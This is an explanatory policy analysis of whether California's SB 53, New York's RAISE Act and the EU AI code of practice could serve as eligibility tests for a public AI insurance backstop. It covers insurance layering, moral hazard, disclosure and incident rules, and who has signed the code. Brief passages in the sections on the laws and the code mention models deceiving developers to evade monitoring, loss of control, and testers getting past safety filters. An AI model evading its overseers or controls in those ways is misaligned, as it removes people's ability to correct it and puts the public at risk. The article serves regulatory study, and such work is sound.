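# Using California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice as eligibility standards for a public AI insurance backstop

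## Public backstops for AI losses and what an eligibility test has to do

A public backstop for AI losses would be a government promise to pay for damage from artificial intelligence beyond what private insurers, or the companies responsible, can cover. Governments have made such promises for terrorism and nuclear accidents, where insurers would not cover the largest losses alone. Since 2024, several writers have proposed an AI backstop, mostly for developers of the most capable models.

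Any such scheme needs an eligibility test, which sets the conditions that a developer, or its insurer, must meet before the backstop covers it. A legislature could write these conditions from scratch or borrow them from rules that developers already face. The most likely candidates are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The two state laws cover how developers disclose catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Companies sign the EU code as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Whether these rules would be suitable depends on what the eligibility test has to achieve, which in turn depends on how the cover works.

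### How cover is layered

A company insured against a large loss usually pays the first part of the loss itself. This part is called the retention, and it works like the excess on a car policy. A private insurer pays the next part, up to a limit in the contract, and recovers some of that money through its own insurance, called reinsurance. Some schemes add a pool to which every company in the industry contributes after an accident at any one of them. The public backstop covers losses above all these layers.

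In a hypothetical backstop, a developer pays the first $50 million of a loss, its insurers pay the next $450 million, and an industry pool pays up to $10 billion above that. An accident that costs $15 billion would exhaust all three layers and leave the government to pay the remaining $4.5 billion. The government would pay nothing for a $300 million accident, because the developer and its insurers would cover it.

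A government can back AI losses by reinsuring insurers or by indemnifying developers directly, promising to pay their liabilities itself. The US terrorism programme, which Congress created in 2002 after the September 11 attacks, reinsures insurers. As Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe it, certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses. After an attack, each insurer pays a deductible based on its premiums, then a share of the claims above it. Once losses pass a threshold, the federal government pays most of the rest. If total insured losses stay below a level fixed by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of its outlay through surcharges on later premiums. Only insurers take part in this programme, so a condition of entry would bind their customers only if insurers passed it on.

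### Why private insurers are pulling back

Private insurance cover for AI is limited and shrinking, though how fast is hard to say. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses, effective January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers have filed for AI exclusions and that state commissioners have approved over 80 percent of the requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley's wording bars any claim over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff's complaint mentions AI.

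By filing for exclusions, insurers have clearly acquired the right to stop covering AI losses, but the evidence that they have used it on a large scale is weaker. AIG secured the option and has said it has no current plans to use it. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, reported that two RAND Corporation researchers read the filings and found that the largest group of insurers has taken no position, with policies that neither include nor exclude AI. RAND has no data on how many insurers adopted the new standard clauses. But in November Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

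OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount. The company warns investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance market's capacity, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

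One reason for the reluctance is a lack of data. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that the law does not require companies to report many AI incidents and that cyberattack victims may never learn whether AI was involved. Known claims also vary widely in size. CSIS lists both a loss of 812 Canadian dollars over a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot and a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries.

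Cristian Trout, a researcher at a company that sells AI insurance, thinks people make too much of the lack of data. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that every new risk starts without data and that testers can stress a live AI system far more cheaply than a reactor. Nuclear insurers in the 1970s had almost no history to work from, yet their estimate of one serious incident in 400 reactor-years was of the right order of magnitude, while the latest government report at the time gave an estimate of one in 20,000.

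Correlated claims are the harder problem, because better data would not remove them. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim. The expected bill is $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the actual bill will almost always fall between $70 million and $130 million, and the insurer can set aside capital for that. Now suppose that all 10,000 customers run the same AI model and that claims come only when the model fails. The expected bill is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and $10 billion in the other. Insurers worry about something like this with AI because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. That count comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an AI insurance market with many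 insurers and brokers among its authors.

CSIS reports that two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, think fears of a failing AI insurance market will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyber risk. Their argument seems plausible for losses like a chatbot promising the wrong refund, but it is much less reassuring about a loss expected once in a hundred years.

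### The proposals

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of coverage. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, would have to buy private liability insurance. An industry-run pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure the extreme ones. The abstract also refers to "adaptive eligibility criteria" that would let oversight change over time.

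Trout's earlier plan, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), does without insurers and has the government indemnify developers directly, for a fee. Every developer whose training run exceeds a threshold of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms, must take part and pay a fee for each run. A government agency estimates how bad various disasters would be and regularly surveys experts, including developers, on how likely they are. To encourage honest answers, the agency pays respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a formula that rewards an answer for being more common than the respondents as a group predicted. Under this formula, each respondent does best by answering honestly if most others do. A developer would still have a reason to understate its own risk, so the agency can exclude that developer's answers when setting its fee. A developer that skipped the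 last survey is barred from training a new frontier model.

This scheme charges reckless developers more instead of requiring developers to meet a safety standard. If the survey worked, an eligibility test would add little. Trout concedes that the mechanism needs more empirical testing, and a government that could not trust the price would need another way to distinguish careful developers from reckless ones.

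The CSIS proposal is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law on nuclear accidents. Private parties cover a first layer of losses, the industry funds a second, and the federal government backs both. CSIS cites roughly $500 million for the first layer and low tens of billions of dollars for the second. These figures are close to the nuclear layers, which Trout and colleagues put at about $500 million and $13 billion, so they are better read as an analogy than as an estimate of AI losses. CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents, because nobody can size the layers without loss data.

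What CSIS specifies is a trigger for payment, not a test for entry. The law would define a category of model failure, a threshold of total losses, and an official who certifies that both conditions hold. CSIS does recommend, separately, that governments license independent bodies to verify AI systems. It does not make their approval a condition of the backstop. (Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of these bodies, sponsored the paper.)

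Trout and colleagues come closer to an entry test. They observe that a government that commits in advance can ask for something in return, and they suggest security requirements, transparency mandates or premium contributions. They do not specify which security requirements or whose transparency mandates would apply.

In September 2026, CSIS still treated an AI backstop as something for Congress to prepare. The existing US terrorism insurance programme covers cyberattacks only if the government certifies them as terrorism, so it excludes accidents. China has moved partway toward a backstop. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines that call for a national risk-reserve system to support insurance in priority technologies, including AI. The guidelines aim to expand the insurance market and do not amount to a standing promise to pay for catastrophes.

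None of these proposals, as described here, names SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU code as its eligibility test. The abstract of the published version of Stetler's article describes regulation in the European Union and California as existing legal responses that leave a gap for reinsurance to fill. Using the three instruments to decide who gets cover goes beyond these proposals and needs a separate justification.

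### Moral hazard

The reason for an eligibility test is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the loss. How much moral hazard a backstop creates depends on A, the size of loss at which the government starts to pay. Let W be the most a developer could pay before it went bankrupt. If we ignore private insurance and industry pools, the developer bears min(L, W) of a loss L without a backstop and min(L, W, A) with one. The backstop therefore reduces what the developer bears only when A is smaller than W.

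A backstop that covers only losses beyond the developer's total assets doesn't weaken its financial incentive to take care, because bankruptcy already spares it from paying those losses. The backstop pays victims who would otherwise get nothing. One that starts lower does weaken the incentive, but it also benefits the developer, which gives the developer a reason to meet conditions. In a voluntary scheme, an eligibility test therefore influences developers most in the same cases where moral hazard makes the test necessary.

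Some moral hazard exists even without a public backstop. Trout and colleagues argue that a government cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave disaster victims without help, so companies may already count on a rescue. On this view, an explicit backstop with conditions could improve on the implicit one, but the conditions have to actually constrain companies. They also call the US terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

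*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several tools that private insurers have against the problem. They leave the customer with part of the loss, price each customer's risk, monitor behaviour, attach safety conditions to cover, and refuse claims from customers who broke the terms. The proposals above rely mainly on the first two, and an eligibility test adds safety conditions.

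### Five requirements

An eligibility test is worth having only if it applies to the parties whose losses the backstop covers and separates careful parties from careless ones. Compliance must be provable at reasonable cost. The test must also keep working once money depends on the result, and be definite enough to apply in law.

Deciding whom an eligibility test should cover is difficult because the party that causes an AI loss is often not the party that suffers or insures it. A fault in one model could hurt thousands of businesses that use it, and OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what that customer paid over the previous twelve months. If a government reinsures those businesses' policies but tests only developers, the businesses can deploy AI carelessly without losing public cover. If the government indemnifies developers instead, and the test applies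 only to the largest, it must either exclude the others or cover them without testing them.

Cyber insurance shows what happens when insurers cannot tell which customers have good security. Schwarcz and Wolff describe long questionnaires that miss how a company has set up its encryption or logins. Insurers fall back on revenue and industry sector to set premiums, so a company that spends more on security sees little benefit. Trout sees some value even in this pricing, because premiums that rise with a company's size still discourage excessive activity. A pass-or-fail eligibility test lacks that effect, and it changes nothing if every developer passes. It is not obvious what a stricter test should require, because Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on how to make AI systems safer beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency and adversarial testing.

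Proof costs money, and judging it takes expertise. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers kept using questionnaires because customers disliked intrusive checks and could switch insurers. More recently, according to Trout, cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the data. A government running the only backstop would not risk losing customers to a less strict rival, but it would still need people who can evaluate a frontier model. Developers will stay out of a voluntary scheme if the check costs more than the cover is worth.

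Evidence can also get worse when a payout depends on it. After cyber incidents, lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes stopped investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because they feared a plaintiff would use the record. AI developers would have a similar reason to be less frank if admitting a weakness could cost them billions in public cover. An eligibility test that relies on developers' own statements has to work despite that incentive.

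An eligibility test also has to be clear enough for courts to apply. The drug maker Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to roughly $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. CSIS concludes from the dispute that Congress should define what triggers a backstop before any loss occurs. Eligibility should also be defined in advance, because after a catastrophe a judge would have to be able to determine whether a particular developer met the test on the relevant date. A phrase like "reasonable safety practices" would leave billions of dollars dependent on the judge's interpretation.

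## What California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to publish certain documents and report certain events, usually by a deadline, so a court could often check compliance from dates and documents. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley Rein, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, then signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

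The amendment replaced the Act's text with one that closely follows California's. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the California law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define the main terms in almost the same words. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A few duties apply to every frontier developer, but most apply only to large ones.

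### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework sets out how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which both laws define roughly as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind. It has to address ten subjects:

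1. how the developer draws on national and international standards and on industry best practice
2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. the mitigations it applies in light of those assessments
4. how it reviews the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house
5. its use of outside parties to assess risks and mitigations
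6. when it updates the framework, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures
7. how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and tampering
8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
9. the internal governance that makes sure all this happens
10. how it manages catastrophic risk from its own in-house use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

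California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer approaches these subjects, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer handles them. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, suggests that New York may expect slightly more implementation because it uses "handles" rather than "approaches", though the difference may have no practical effect. The words "in detail" look more important. A framework that says only that the developer consults outside experts when it thinks this would help arguably describes an approach, so it might pass in California, but it would be hard to call detailed.

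Neither law specifies how good the developer's framework must be. The developer picks its own thresholds and mitigations, and Gluck notes that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. But once the framework exists, the developer must follow it, and the state attorney general can sue over violations.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. It can make a material change without the state's approval, but must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore weaken a commitment on June 1 and leave the old version on its website until July 1. If an accident happened on June 15, anyone deciding whether the developer had been eligible for a backstop would need to know which version counted.

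### Reports on models and incidents

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report has seven items, which most companies would put on a product page anyway: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

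Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies often publish with a new model.

A developer needs no transparency report for a model it keeps for its own use, because the duty begins when others get access. However, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California, these summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and a developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it notifies that office. In New York, the state's oversight office has to agree to the change.

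All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. Both laws list four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- death or bodily injury that results from someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights
- death or bodily injury that results from loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

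Only the last of these can occur without harming anyone. A developer that discovers the theft of its most capable model's weights does not have to report it under these laws until the theft leads to injury or catastrophic harm. The incident reports would therefore contain little data on near misses for insurers, who also cannot read them because both states exempt them from public-records requests. California will produce yearly reports with anonymised totals from January 2027, and New York will do so from January 2028.

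California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours. Under the current section of the state's code, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), that period starts either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on March 1, 2027, a developer's staff find logs suggesting that a model they had lost control of injured someone, and that they confirm this on March 8. If the logs are enough for a reasonable belief, the natural reading of New York's rule puts the deadline at 9 a.m. on March 4. SB 53 does not define discovery, so California's deadline would be March 16 if the logs are enough, or March 23 if discovery means confirmation.

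If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### Redactions and false statements

Frontier developers of any size may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither law gives a regulator an express right to see the unredacted text on request. A backstop agency would probably want that right, because a developer could have good security reasons to redact the safeguards the agency needs to evaluate.

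The laws also forbid every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their framework. Neither ban covers a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. The exception requires both, so a developer is still liable for a materially false statement that it sincerely but unreasonably believed.

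These bans should make developers' statements somewhat more trustworthy as evidence of eligibility. But they mainly cover lies and careless statements, so an honest developer can say very little without violating them.

California also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who raises a concern through it monthly updates on the investigation. The RAISE Act has no equivalent, so New York depends more on what companies choose to tell it.

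### Penalties and New York's oversight office

The main differences between the two laws are as follows.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | "describes how" | "describes in detail how" |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Developer can change it | Office must agree to changes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
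| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Cost of oversight | No charge to developers | Large developers pay a share |
| General rulemaking power | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

For three violations, a developer could pay at most $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. These are small sums for the companies concerned. A developer that barely qualifies as large has annual revenue of about $500 million, so a $1 million penalty would be 0.2 percent of that.

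In both states, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report a critical safety incident would break the law, but neither attorney general could recover a civil penalty from it under these provisions. The state would have little reason to investigate, and a backstop that accepted smaller developers could not treat the absence of a penalty as evidence that they had complied.

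Only New York requires registration. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), another section of the code, bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the oversight costs. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and no safety information. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The state must publish a list of the companies that have filed, which a backstop agency could use to identify large developers easily. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), the registration portal opened on November 10, and companies have until January 1, 2027, to register.

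The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the scheme. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that a former compliance executive at an AI security company would join as deputy director. The attorney general, who brings cases for most violations, announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

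DIGIT is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. If a public backstop reinsured insurance companies, one department would oversee both the insurers selling AI cover in New York and the developers whose models could cause the claims, which could help with checking eligibility. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, and California can send incident reports to the federal government. But neither state has to share anything with a backstop agency, and neither law mentions insurance.

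New York's DIGIT can also write rules. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's analysis, contrasts this with the much narrower powers of California's Department of Technology, which can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. DIGIT may adopt rules as needed to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as information after an incident. It could probably make developers disclose much more. A rule requiring particular safeguards would be harder to justify under that wording, since the Act contains no such requirement.

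### What the RAISE amendment removed

The 2025 version of the RAISE Act banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required appropriate safeguards against that risk. The 2026 amendment removed both duties. It also removed the duty to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, the state's right to see safety protocols almost unredacted, and the provisions for court injunctions and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

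Hochul objected in her signing memorandum, which DWT quotes, that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This is a fair criticism of a phrase like "unreasonable risk", and anyone drafting an eligibility test would face the same problem. New York solved it by dropping the standard, though it could have tried to define it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirements for annual independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticized SB 53 for, among other things, lacking a duty to avoid unreasonably risky releases. It held up the RAISE bill as a better example, but New York removed that duty from the bill four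 months later.

Some New York lawmakers want much stronger rules. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a bill introduced at the end of October would have state-licensed examiners evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. It would also let DIGIT limit the computing power used for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities. Because the bill is not law, an eligibility test based on current law could not rely on these provisions.

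### Publishing, acting and achieving safety

A law can require a developer to publish or report something, take some other action, or achieve a level of safety. An eligibility test meant to separate careful developers from careless ones would ideally include some duties of the third kind. The table sorts the duties in both laws into these three kinds. Reports to the state and notices to employees count as publishing, as do the bans on false statements, because those bans govern what developers say.

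| Kind of duty | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Publish or report something | Basic transparency report; incident reports; explanation of redactions; no false statements about catastrophic risk; notice to employees of their rights (California) | Framework; changes to it, with reasons; risk summaries in the transparency report; internal-use summaries; no false statements about following the framework; disclosure statement (New York) |
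| Do something | Keep unredacted documents for five years; refrain from silencing or punishing whistleblowers (California) | Implement and comply with the framework; review it yearly; run an anonymous reporting channel (California); pay a share of oversight costs (New York) |
| Achieve a level of safety | None | None |

Eleven of these duties require publishing or reporting, six require other actions, and none sets a level of safety, though the exact counts depend on how a few of the duties are divided. Both laws say that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but that sentence is in the legislatures' findings and statements of intent, and the penalty provisions don't cover it.

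The closest thing to a safety standard in either law is a developer's duty to comply with its own framework, because the developer can write a standard into it. Suppose one developer's framework promises not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless outside testers have tried and failed to break its safeguards. If the testers succeed and the company releases the model anyway, it has violated both laws. Another developer's framework might promise only that senior managers will consider the test results before release. That company could get the same results, have its managers consider them, and release an equally dangerous model while still complying.

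## What the EU code of practice requires and what signing it shows

A company that signs the safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice promises not to release a model unless it has determined that the model's risks are acceptable. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such rule. But companies sign voluntarily and make that determination themselves, so the rule's strength depends on the law behind the code and the regulator that enforces it.

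### A binding law and a voluntary code

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission under Article 52, and Article 55 requires it to:

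- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity

Article 56 of the EU AI Act leaves it to codes of practice to spell out what adequate cybersecurity is and how to assess a systemic risk. Independent experts wrote the current code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Two of its three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), sets out ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk.

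The European Commission has confirmed the code as an "adequate voluntary tool" for showing compliance with the Act, according to its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show compliance by other means, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Signing doesn't prove compliance either, because the chapter states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it. A company could follow the code and still break the Act, or depart from the code without breaking the Act if it met the same duty in another way.

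Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violating the Act or failing to cooperate with the Commission. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, far above the maximum under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

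### From a cyberattack threshold to a release decision

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, the counterpart of the frontier AI framework in the American laws. The framework describes how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, which risks it will accept, and what safeguards it will need as its models become more capable. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model. Within five business days of approving it, the company must give access to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without the redactions that the American laws allow.

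Before each release, the company goes through a full assessment, which starts with identifying the model's systemic risks. It has to look for possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must always include four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps to cause an attack or accident
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
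- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Suppose a developer wants to release a model with strong programming skills. It has to assess cyber offence even if it considers an attack unlikely. It writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into a power company.

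Next, the developer analyses the risk by studying past incidents, testing the model, working out how an attack could unfold, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers must get at least as much out of the model as the gang could, so if the gang could retrain the model to stop refusing requests, the testers need to account for that. The final estimate can be a probability or a word like "moderate" or "critical", but a word would be of little use to an insurer setting a premium.

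The developer then compares the results with the criteria in its framework. For each of the four listed risks, the framework must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Suppose this developer has defined three tiers for cyber offence:

1. The model can exploit known flaws in a poorly defended network.
2. It can break into a well-defended corporate network, without human help, in at least half of test runs.
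3. It can do the same to the control systems of a power grid.

The developer chose these tiers itself, but the code also requires a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, improvements after the tests, and safeguards that fail. Suppose the developer therefore places the model in tier 2 once it succeeds in 25 percent of runs. The model breaks into the corporate network in 6 of 20 runs, or 30 percent, so the margin moves it from tier 1 to tier 2.

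A developer can still release a model that reaches a tier. The framework describes the safeguards for each tier, and in this case tier 2 calls for a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. Safeguards have to be robust against people who try to get around them. If testers defeat the filter within a day and the developer concludes that the risk is unacceptable, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. If it then limits the strongest cyber functions to vetted customers and testers fail to get through in three weeks of trying, it can decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and release the model.

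The company must also protect the model from theft. It sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. The code defines such a group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. An appendix lists measures such as encrypting model weights and checking the backgrounds of staff with access to them. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security rules do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download.

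By the time of release, the company must send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. The report includes all test results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The company can release the model without waiting for the office to approve the report.

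The company must update its report whenever it has reason to believe that the report's justification no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

The code also covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) groups the roles into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A large company is presumed to comply if, among other things, the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or product development. An insurer could check this fairly easily from an organisation chart, but could not tell from the chart whether anyone listens to that executive.

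### Independent external evaluation

Signatories must test their own models and also have outsiders evaluate them. The evaluators cannot depend on the company financially or operationally, and they need expertise in the risk being evaluated, experience with model evaluations and good information security. The company chooses them and explains its choice in the Model Report. It must also give them adequate access and time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

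The first exception to outside evaluation covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. It applies if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. The reference model can be one released before the chapter was published in July 2025, if the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company can therefore skip outside evaluation of a new model by comparing it with one that never went through the code's process.

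A company can also go without evaluators if it searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified. The code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is probably necessary because few organisations have the skills to test a frontier model, but it makes the code's protection weakest where outside expertise is scarce.

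An insurer therefore can't assume that outsiders tested a signatory's model. Even if they did, they didn't check whether the company followed its framework. The standards for evaluators are also still developing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

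### Incident deadlines

The deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or violation of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

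The deadline for the first report runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

If a company discovered on June 1 that thieves had copied its model weights, the code would require it to report the theft to the AI Office by June 6. The theft alone would not trigger a report under the American laws. The code's final reports must also describe patterns from monitoring that are probably connected to the incident, which can include data on near misses. Insurers would find this information much more useful than the American reports, if they could see it.

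### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The list had about 26 companies at the start, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

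xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta publicly refused to sign the code. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by March 2026 either. These companies still have to comply with Article 55 if they place models with systemic risk on the EU market. A backstop that accepted only signatories would exclude them even if their safeguards were as good as Google's.

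The list also includes companies that the safety chapter may not affect. The European Commission lets a developer sign that chapter even if it neither has nor plans to build a model with systemic risk.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

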